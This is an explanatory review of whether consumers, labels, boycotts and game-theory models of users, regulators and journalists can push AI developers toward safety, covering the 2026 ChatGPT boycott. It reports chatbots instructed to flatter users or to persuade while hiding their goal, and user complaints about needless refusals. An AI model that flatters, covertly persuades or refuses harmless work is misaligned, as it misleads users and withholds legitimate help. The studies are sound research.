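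A handful of companies make most of the leading AI models, and comparing nine developers is much easier than inspecting tens of thousands of restaurants. Good ratings of a product's harm to its user therefore seem achievable. But even an excellent rating of harm to others would not do much to reduce that harm through consumer choice. American car safety stars have mostly described how well a car protects the people inside it, which is what its buyer wants to know.

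### Experiments with labels on chatbots

A rating helps people choose a product. A warning label is also supposed to protect them while they use it, and this effect is easier to test than a rating's effect on a whole industry.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They analysed the responses of 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for instance over excluding somebody or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot that had secret instructions to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of these banners above the whole conversation:

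- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings made people slightly less trusting. The largest effect was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, which covers qualities like honesty. This means a randomly chosen person who saw that warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

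The advice influenced people about as much with a warning as without one. Those who saw a warning were not significantly less sure that they were in the right, nor significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. They are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, and the researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter. For willingness to make amends, though, the strongest warning's benefit was at most about 0.09. Relying on any of these banners to protect people would be unwise.

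People who saw the warnings discounted the chatbot but not its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this is because a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that flattery fools others but doubt that it is fooling them. A warning could backfire if it makes users think they understand the system well enough to rely on it.

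Legislators in California and New York have taken up disclosures and warnings of this kind, and since August 2026 the European Union has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Just before the European rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such disclosures in political persuasion. They asked 1,500 British adults their opinion of a policy, had them talk with a chatbot that argued for it, and then asked again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and hide its goal.

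Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by a practically identical 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it, since about 98% of the people who saw no label also knew that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

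A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it was to argue for and an order to conceal its purpose. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, so the disclosure removed about half of the persuasion. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who read the instructions also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

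This is the most encouraging result of its kind, though half of the persuasive effect remained. The disclosure might also become less effective once people have seen it many times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of it reduced the persuasion. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal could alarm people more than learning the goal itself. In real life, the organisation running the chatbot would describe the chatbot's purpose and could lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be compulsory and open to outside checks.

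Labels could also appear on individual answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong, and some of the errors were serious. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as "high confidence", "30%" or icons for the sources behind the answer.

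Participants could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average on a five-point scale of accuracy. A high-confidence indicator raised ratings by about the same small amount compared with a low-confidence one, whether or not the answer was correct. A badly calibrated indicator could therefore mislead people about as much as a good one would help them. After the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. This last result is less relevant to real use, because users need help before they know whether an answer is correct, and they may never find out.

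Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the indicators were weak. Some read "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Someone who believes that might stop checking answers altogether.

Favourable labels carry a related risk. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read about driving assistance that experts called either "trustworthy" or "reliable". People who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but they judged particular situations no differently. Only two of the 13 outcomes differed, so chance may explain some of this. Even so, a company would have a reason to prefer a vague term like "trustworthy" to a measured failure rate.

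The disclosure that worked gave people new information about the conversation they were about to start, and it was obvious how to use it. Anyone who knows that a chatbot has been instructed to argue for a policy can discount its arguments. People already knew what the "AI" labels disclosed. Users who were warned that the chatbot *may* agree with them when they are wrong still had to judge whether they were wrong this time, and the flattery had distorted that judgment. No single experiment has compared all of these labels, and opinions about a policy may be easier to protect than opinions about oneself. Still, a notice describing what a company built its chatbot to do, such as keep people talking, looks more promising than another reminder that it is a machine.

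A label that fails to protect the person reading it could still put pressure on the developer. The people who saw the warnings about flattery said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again, and a company would notice if enough of them followed through. That pressure would mostly disappear if a law required the same banner on every chatbot, because the banner would give customers no reason to prefer one over another. In the persuasion experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, so a good disclosure may create support for regulation even where it doesn't change what customers do.

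## Whether users choose and pay for safer AI

A rating or label puts commercial pressure on an AI developer only if enough people will pay more for the safer product or switch to it. In surveys, many users of AI assistants say they would pay for protection, though mostly to protect themselves. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 gives some idea of what users do when they object to how a developer treats other people.

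### What people say they would pay

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. But among the 592 people who ranked both ChatGPT and Claude for trustworthiness, 59% ranked Claude higher, so people evidently choose their main assistant for reasons besides trustworthiness.

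Of Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude creates trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to try it.

Zou also ran a choice experiment, a survey in which each participant saw six pairs of imaginary AI plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its AI on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

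Nobody had to say what a feature was worth. Zou worked it out from the choices, using a statistical model that gives each plan a score:

V = β₁ × (human review) + β₂ × (training) + β₃ × (sponsored answers) + β₄ × (price)

The first three items are 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β measures how strongly an item affects people's choices. The chance that somebody picks plan A over plan B is

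e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Zou found the values of β that best fit the choices people made. Dividing β₁ by β₄ then gives the price cut that would make up for human review. This is the willingness to pay to avoid it, meaning the highest price a typical participant would pay for a plan without it. The results were:

| Feature of the plan | Value per month | Increase in the chance of choosing the plan |
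|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 11.6 percentage points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 percentage points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 percentage points |

Each extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, so the numbers in the two columns are similar. For highly sensitive tasks, the value people placed on avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

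These figures measure what users would pay for how their own data is handled. They don't measure what anyone would pay to protect other people, and the two aims can conflict. A company can use human reviewers to catch someone planning a crime with its chatbot, so a customer who pays to keep reviewers from reading their chats may gain privacy but make other people less safe.

Hypothetical choices can also easily overstate what people would pay. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. More than half said they would downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. On a $20 plan, that rise is $5, less than half of the $11.20 that Zou's participants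 would supposedly pay to avoid human review. The two groups differ, and an ordinary price rise gives the customer nothing new, but the comparison makes $11.20 look rather high.

Lack of information may explain part of the gap between concern and action. About 60% of Zou's participants didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowledge predicted the use of these tools better than concern did. Perhaps knowing the policy leads people to protect themselves, or perhaps careful people are more likely both to learn the policy and to use the tools.

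*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used small amounts of real money. The 610 participants could take a basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI system personal data and get a basket worth 35. The shared data might leak to a seller, who would then charge the participant 30 coins more in a later purchase. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a leak.

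When people knew that the risk was 30%, about half shared their data, whether they faced a leak or the lottery. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the lottery group still shared, but only 42% of those who risked a leak of their preferences and 34% of those who risked a leak of their age, gender and income did. A vague risk to privacy therefore put people off more than a known one. This gives a developer with a good record some reason to publish its numbers, if customers believe them.

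Participants could then bid for a label that would identify safe AI systems and so remove the risk from a second round. The label's monetary value was at most 15 coins (30 cents), because anyone worried about a leak could take the ordinary basket instead. People who had shared their data still bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6.

Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency, but that may overstate it. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so a person with no idea what to bid might well have picked a number near 15. People in the lottery group also bid about as much as everyone else, although they had no leak to fear, so the bids look more like a dislike of losing money than a desire for privacy. Later, people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while people who had lost the lottery did not, which is some sign of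 real concern about privacy.

Older choice experiments studied transparency, meaning whether an assistant explains how it reaches its decisions. *Consumers are willing to pay a price* (2022) surveyed more than 1,000 Germans, who valued these explanations but would accept only minor costs for them. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes an experiment with 833 Japanese adults. Transparency affected their choices more than performance did, but they too were reluctant to pick an expensive assistant.

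None of these four studies measured how much people would pay to protect third parties from an AI system. The nearest thing they tested was energy use, which mostly harms people other than the user and was included in the German and Japanese experiments. German participants hardly cared about it, and Japanese participants cared about it less than about performance. People might well pay more to prevent a cyberattack or a disaster than to save electricity, but these results give little reason to expect that customers will pay much to protect strangers.

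### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology within six months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included the main limits Anthropic had asked for, but many ChatGPT users didn't believe him or thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival's principled stand.

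*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) tracked the reaction using estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before (a 295% increase). Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude also reached first place in Apple's American app store that day, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, Claude's American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

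The number of people who left is much less clear, because Lee gives percentages, not counts. If very few people delete an app on a normal day, four times as many is still very few. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that drop may have been due to the weekend, and Lee puts the fall at only 2% compared with the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

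QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, published much higher numbers, but they are hard to trust. Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC* reported that organisers spoke of more than 17,000 sign-ups while the campaign claimed 700,000 commitments on its website, and that nobody had independent proof of mass cancellations. The campaign's claim had risen to 2.5 million by early March, and *Raving Against the Machine* later put the number of cancelled subscriptions at over four million. The website's counter seems to have included anyone who ticked any of several pledges, only one of which was to cancel a paid subscription.

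In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto estimated what a large boycott would cost OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, and roughly one in twenty paid. If 10 million typical users left, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. The boycott presumably attracted a larger share of paying users, since its point was to get people to cancel subscriptions. But even if all four million people in the highest claim of the boycott's size had been paying $20 a month, the loss would be only about 3% of the target. Losing free users may save the company money, because answering their questions uses computing power.

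### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had quickly agreed on new contract wording after a widespread backlash, but had not yet formally signed it. The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covered personal information that the government buys. The earlier version had mentioned only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location records and browsing histories from data brokers. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

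Altman told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". This happened within about three days, before OpenAI could have known how much revenue it would lose. The company was probably reacting more to embarrassment, and perhaps to its staff's feelings, than to financial losses. A boycott may therefore influence a company sooner than lost sales would, but only while the story is in the news.

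It is difficult to judge how much safer the new wording made anyone. It rules out only *intentional* surveillance, and it leaves the Pentagon to interpret what the law allows. According to Newser's *Altman*, which summarises New York Times reporting, OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic rejected. In return, it won the right to build technical safeguards into the system and to have some employees oversee safety inside the Pentagon. The reported additions covered surveillance but not autonomous weapons, and they did not affect how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

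### Safety motives and political ones

Some of the people who quit were worried about safety. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), QuitGPT said that the Pentagon deal put everyone at risk of "lethal AI" and would allow killer robots and mass surveillance. If customers left for this reason, they acted on behalf of people who never chose the product, which the choice experiments gave little reason to expect.

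But QuitGPT started in January, before the Pentagon deal, and its first complaints were political. They were about donations of $12.5 million each by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a group supporting Trump, and about the US immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applications. The historian Rutger Bregman made the case for quitting in the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Other users were annoyed that OpenAI had introduced advertising. The app data can't separate these groups, and a person could easily have belonged to several.

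The mixture affects what a developer learns from losing customers. OpenAI could reasonably have decided to avoid unpopular deals, or to announce them more carefully, without deciding to spend more on safety. Also, once a limit on autonomous weapons looks like a party position, a developer that adopts it may gain some customers and lose others. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites a poll in which 56% of American consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that took a political stance they disagreed with.

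### What remained months later

By the middle of 2026, ChatGPT's share of active users had fallen below half for the first time. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. This can't simply be credited to the boycott, because ChatGPT was already losing share before the Pentagon deal. According to Alberto, its share of the American market for AI apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. The 45.3% and the later 46.4% measure different things, so they don't show a recovery.

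The number of ChatGPT users also kept growing. The American Bazaar reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users by mid-2026, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. A boycott could have hurt OpenAI by slowing this growth, even if the number of users never fell, but nobody knows how fast ChatGPT would have grown without a boycott.

The gains for Claude are easier to see. Epoch AI surveyed American adults three times and found that the share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April, so the increase lasted into early April. The first survey took place several days after the boycott began, so the true rise may have been larger. However, each survey included fewer than a hundred Claude users, the trend is only just statistically significant, and Epoch AI didn't ask people why they used Claude.

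Many of these people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* cites a Sensor Tower finding that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first three months of 2026 were using ChatGPT only 5% less a month later. Some of them had installed Claude before the boycott or for unrelated reasons, but the drop would have been much bigger if a large part of the group had quit ChatGPT.

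This fits an earlier pattern. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), which used worldwide mobile app data from May 2023 to December 2025, found that Claude gained users when OpenAI released a new model, and vice versa. The whole market grew with every major release. In the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers, said the boycott had a similar effect, with OpenAI's active users staying roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply, because the dispute drew attention to AI assistants in general. He was commenting on later events, not reporting a finding of the study, but his account agrees with Sensor Tower's figures.

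If McCarthy is right, the boycott rewarded a company for refusing certain uses of its AI but did little to punish the company that accepted the contract. It probably also left frontier developers as a group with more users and money, which people who fear a race between these companies may not see as progress.

Switching between assistants was easy enough. Of the 170 people who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers, 82% used at least two assistants, and they were about equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly from online technology forums, so their participants were probably more willing than most people to try new tools. In Zou's more representative sample, four in five users had also tried a second assistant, but only 43% regularly relied on different assistants for different tasks. The main obstacle to switching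 is losing the history of conversations and preferences that an assistant builds up, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing this history from other assistants.

Easy switching helps a boycott start because joining takes little effort. It also weakens the boycott later, since users can return just as easily or keep both apps. A company has less reason to change if it loses a customer for two weeks than if it loses one for years.

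### A boycott of all generative AI

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for something much broader, a boycott of generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading developers admit to building something very dangerous, have no serious plan for controlling it, and never asked the public for permission. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he worries about AI-designed diseases, wars that start from AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

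Marcus wants companies to stop building, or at least releasing, AI that people can't rely on to follow instructions until there is a better technical solution. He would prefer the government to act but says he has lost faith that it will, so he leans towards a boycott as a last resort. Unlike the campaign against ChatGPT, this boycott would target catastrophic risk directly, and it wouldn't simply send customers from one frontier developer to another.

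Marcus's boycott would also be far harder to organise. Bregman argued that the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 succeeded because they were narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. Marcus's has several targets, and people would have to give up a useful kind of product altogether. Each person who joined would bear the full loss of going without it, while almost all of the benefit would go to others.

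Other writers had already questioned whether boycotts of AI could work. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, published that June, Cecile (2026) shares many of the critics' fears but argues that people cannot boycott AI out of existence, and that the urge to do so, though admirable, will not solve the problem. A harsher opinion piece in Independent Australia says that cancelling a chatbot subscription makes people feel morally superior but does not reduce the power of the technology companies. Both arguments are stronger against the hope of stopping AI than against the hope of changing one company's policy, which OpenAI's revised contract suggests is sometimes possible.

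Marcus expects opponents to object that China would carry on regardless. He answers that the United States should make a deal with China. He may well be right, but customers can't negotiate with China, so his boycott would need help from the U.S. government, which he no longer trusts.

So far there is little sign that general hostility worries AI developers. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) argues that developers' public messages show little interest in winning people over, and that they may regret this when they sell shares to the public. Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that QuitGPT was still active as OpenAI considered a share sale. The timing could matter, because investors valuing a company may pay attention to a loss of customers that its managers could otherwise ignore.

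### Customers who want fewer limits

Consumer pressure can also make AI less safe. Awan and colleagues asked people how important nine factors had been in choosing each assistant. Users of Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy the most important factor, at an average of 3.69 out of 5. Content policy had a lower average for every other assistant. Only 26 Grok users answered, so the average is imprecise, but the result suggests that looser limits can attract users.

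A poor safety record didn't stop Grok from growing. Fortune (2026) reported that its share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. xAI didn't earn a reputation for caution in that period, and it later received an F in the AI Safety Index. Grok's loose limits may not explain much of the growth, because it also benefits from its connection with Musk's social network X. However, only 1.8% of Zou's participants used Grok as their main assistant.

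Complaints about restrictions are common among users of other assistants too. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most, 26 of the 170 answers concerned censorship, such as refusals to help with creative writing. Only made-up facts were mentioned more often. Many of these complaints are fair, since refusing to write a harmless crime story protects nobody. But a company that responds by loosening its limits in general may also make it easier to create fake sexual images of real people.

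Only five of the 170 answers mentioned flattery. Some people probably enjoy it, while others don't notice it because the chatbot is agreeing with them. A developer that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree is therefore fixing a fault that few customers have complained about, and it risks annoying those who liked the old version. The experiment with warning labels suggests that telling people about flattery makes them slightly less keen to use the chatbot again, but this gives developers only a weak incentive to reduce it.

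### Business and government buyers

Companies buy AI in much larger amounts than individuals do, so they might be the best hope for market pressure toward safer AI. According to Alberto, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. So a developer with a reputation for caution can do very well with business customers.

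It is less clear that caution is the reason. Anthropic's share was highest in coding, at 54%, and programmers may simply prefer Claude for their work. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with its 7% share overall. Many companies probably decide much as eMarketer advises, by choosing the AI with the best integrations and value for money while also considering the effect on their brand. A business that decides this way will pay to avoid a chatbot that insults its customers, but it has little reason to ask whether the developer's next model could help somebody make a weapon.

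Employers also choose AI products for their employees. In Zou's survey, 28% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal, and employers or schools provided the rest. An employee who distrusts Copilot can complain, but usually can't move the company's spending to another product.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest case of a large customer using its power against a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract after the company refused its terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that this label usually applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

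The Pentagon argued that it should handle national security within the law, without a private company dictating terms. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But existing law may permit uses for which a cautious developer would consider its systems too unreliable. And while an ordinary dissatisfied customer would just take its business elsewhere, the administration also tried to cut the company off from other federal buyers.

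Anthropic gained many customers from the dispute. Lee reports that Claude's subscription revenue through its app rose by 28% on the Friday and by another 25% on the Saturday. The lost contract was worth up to $200 million. If that were a single year's income, Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to replace it. It may have gained that many, but it could not have counted on this when it refused. Refusing would probably have cost a developer much more if it had no famous rival to take customers from, or if it had refused in a week with bigger news.

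## Models in which informed users keep regulators and developers in line

Customers put only weak pressure on developers to protect other people, but they might do more good indirectly, through regulators. If people used AI only when they trusted the body overseeing it, a regulator that did its job badly would drive customers away from the industry and could lose funding as a result. Researchers have studied this with evolutionary game theory, a kind of modelling in which people gradually copy whoever is doing better. Most of these models come from overlapping teams of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

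Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built the basic version. Unlike Tsoy's model of safety investment, it includes users and regulators as players. Each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator, who score points as follows:

- The **user** either trusts an AI product and uses it, or refuses it. A safe product is worth 4 points to the user. An unsafe one is worth less, and may do more harm than good. Refusing is worth 0.
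- The **developer** earns 4 points if the user adopts the product. Making it safe costs 0.5, even if nobody adopts it. A developer whose unsafe product finds a user pays a penalty of 1.5 if the regulator enforces the rules.
- The **regulator** receives 4 points of funding if the user adopts the product, much as a tax on AI sales would provide. Enforcing the rules costs 0.5 in one version and 5 in another, and punishing an offender costs a further 0.5.

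A player sometimes compares scores with another member of the same group and may copy that player's behavior. In the simulations, the chance of copying is about 60% if the other player scores 4 points more, and 50% if their scores are equal.

### When safety pays

A developer that makes its product safe always pays the cost of safety, c. A developer that doesn't will pay the penalty, u, only if the user adopts the product *and* the regulator enforces the rules. If x is the share of users who trust AI and z is the share of regulators who enforce, both happen in a fraction x × z of rounds. Safety therefore pays when

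u × x × z > c

Suppose safety costs a developer 1 and the penalty for neglecting it is 2. If 80% of users trust AI and 80% of regulators enforce the rules, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, so the developer is better off investing in safety. If both shares are 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.72, and the developer is better off neglecting safety.

Under this formula, when wary users avoid AI, x falls and developers have less reason to make it safe. Users in this model can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so careful and careless developers lose the same revenue when users leave. Users' distrust helps only if it affects someone who can tell the difference, such as the regulator.

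### Why regulators stop enforcing

In the basic version, regulators have no incentive to enforce anything. They receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement only adds costs. Regulators that do nothing therefore always get a higher payoff, and the others copy them. Once enforcement stops, developers stop spending money on safety. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful, and nobody uses it if it does more harm than good. Larger penalties make no difference because no regulator imposes them.

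An obvious remedy is for the government to pay regulators a bounty for each offender they catch. If y is the share of developers whose products are safe, enforcement then pays when

x × (1 − y) × (bounty − cost of punishing) > cost of enforcing

In one set of simulations, the bounty was 1.5 points more than the cost of punishing an offender, and enforcement cost 0.5 points. Even if everybody uses AI, enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. When the share falls below a third, regulators lose money by looking for offenders and begin to give up. More developers then break the rules, enforcement becomes profitable again, and the cycle repeats. From other starting points, users never came to trust AI, and both regulation and safety collapsed.

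Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, had already found this weakness in bounties for private regulators, who would compete to inspect AI companies under a government licence. They recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from any that misses an offender. If careless regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. In their main example, that cost is 1 and the payment is 1.2. Many more regulators become diligent than under a bounty, though not all do. However, someone must still check the regulators' work so that the government can find out what they missed.

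### Users who judge the regulator

Alalawi and colleagues also gave that job to users. In this version, every regulator has a public reputation, and discerning users adopt AI only when the regulator's reputation is good. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding. If all developers are already behaving safely, enforcement pays when

funding × x > cost of enforcing

where x is now the share of users who trust AI on this condition. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, one user in eight is enough to make the two sides equal, and any more than that makes enforcement worthwhile. Unlike a bounty, this incentive survives when there are no offenders left, because the regulator needs to keep its reputation.

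When regulation cost 0.5, the simulations settled on trust, enforcement and safe products, whatever the size of the bounty and however dangerous unsafe AI was. They did not when it cost 5. Alalawi and colleagues simulated only those two costs, but their formula puts the limit at 4 once offenders have disappeared, because a regulator won't spend more than 4 to keep funding of 4. At the higher cost, discerning users could even end up worse off, because they refused unsafe AI even when less careful users would have benefited from it.

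### The press as a source of information

Users have to learn about regulators from somebody. In March 2025, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators as a fourth group, with interests of their own. Commentators can pay to investigate, or they can guess and be wrong half the time. Investigating pays when

share of users who follow them × ½ × (reward for being right + loss for being wrong) > cost of investigating

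If every user follows the commentators, the reward and the loss have to add up to more than 1 when an investigation costs 0.5, and to more than 10 when it costs 5. Expensive journalism therefore depends on readers who care a great deal about accuracy.

The effect depends on whom the commentators investigate. Accurate reports about developers let users refuse unsafe products, so developers make safe ones even though the regulators do nothing. Accurate reports about regulators lead to the same result as the three-player model, where enforcement lasts only if it costs less than the funding it protects. Investigating developers therefore looks like the better choice where regulation is expensive or doesn't exist yet.

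But users in this model can only follow the press or refuse AI altogether, while real people can also ignore the press and use whatever they like. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, September 2025) added that option in a model with no regulator. Users could pay for a careful news source that was right 90% of the time, follow a free one that was no more accurate than guessing, use every product, or use none.

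If everyone followed the careful source, a safe developer would make a sale 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. A sale was worth 0.4, so safety would earn a developer an extra 0.32 on average. In the simulations, developers stopped making safe products when safety cost more than about 0.25, probably because not everyone followed the careful source. Cooperation also broke down when the information cost users more than about 0.35, nearly as much as the 0.4 they gained from a safe product.

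Even at lower costs, once good journalism had made products safe, users stopped paying for it and trusted every product. Careless developers then took advantage of them until good journalism was worth paying for again. But 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to collapse, with no safe products and no users. In one example, a population that began with half of its developers making safe products kept repeating the cycle, while one that began with 45% collapsed. Simulations could recover from a collapse if players occasionally tried something new, so a collapse might not be permanent in real life.

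Press reports have sometimes changed a company's conduct. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a Vox investigation into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, after which OpenAI removed the clauses. But embarrassment can explain that change even if OpenAI lost no users, and it probably explains the company's revised Pentagon contract too.

### Users who keep checking

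*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same AI developer ten times and can check its behavior, though each check lowers their payoff. The model treats trust as checking less often, following *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025). One kind of user checks every time until the product has been safe three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time.

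Bashir and colleagues proved that a world in which everyone uses safe AI without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI is greater than the cost of safety. The penalty then keeps developers careful without users having to check. Their simulations set the penalty at 0.1, below the safety cost of 0.5. When the cost of checking was low, developers still behaved safely. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what safe AI was worth to the user, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then stopped using AI.

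When the simulated players learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safety persisted at a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. Some of these players kept experimenting, so a few always checked, and even a few checkers can make cheating unprofitable. A small number of dedicated testers who publish their findings might therefore do much to protect other users.

### Language models as the players

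Simulated players follow simple rules, so in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models make the choices instead. Three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, and their instructions included the payoffs from the original three-player game.

The results depended heavily on the language model. In single games, letting users judge the regulator made OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more likely to follow the rules. This held even when enforcement cost 5, although bad behavior became more common. With Mistral Large, the same change led users to refuse AI, developers to cut corners and regulators to do nothing, even when enforcement cost 0.5. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out well and got worse, while Mistral's recovered after an early dip.

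There is therefore no single cost at which the idea fails in these experiments. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may well play differently. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from the training data, so the experiment is probably better evidence about the two models than about how people would behave.

### How well the assumptions hold

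All of these models express costs in arbitrary points, and nobody has measured whether the cost of overseeing a frontier developer is closer to 0.5 or 5. Alalawi and colleagues think a high cost is plausible, because testing the most advanced systems takes a lot of computing power and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The models can show that an argument is consistent, or that a sensible-looking policy such as a bounty is self-defeating, but they can't predict how likely a good outcome is. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as open questions when users' trust speeds up or slows down a risky AI race, and how scandals change developers' incentives.

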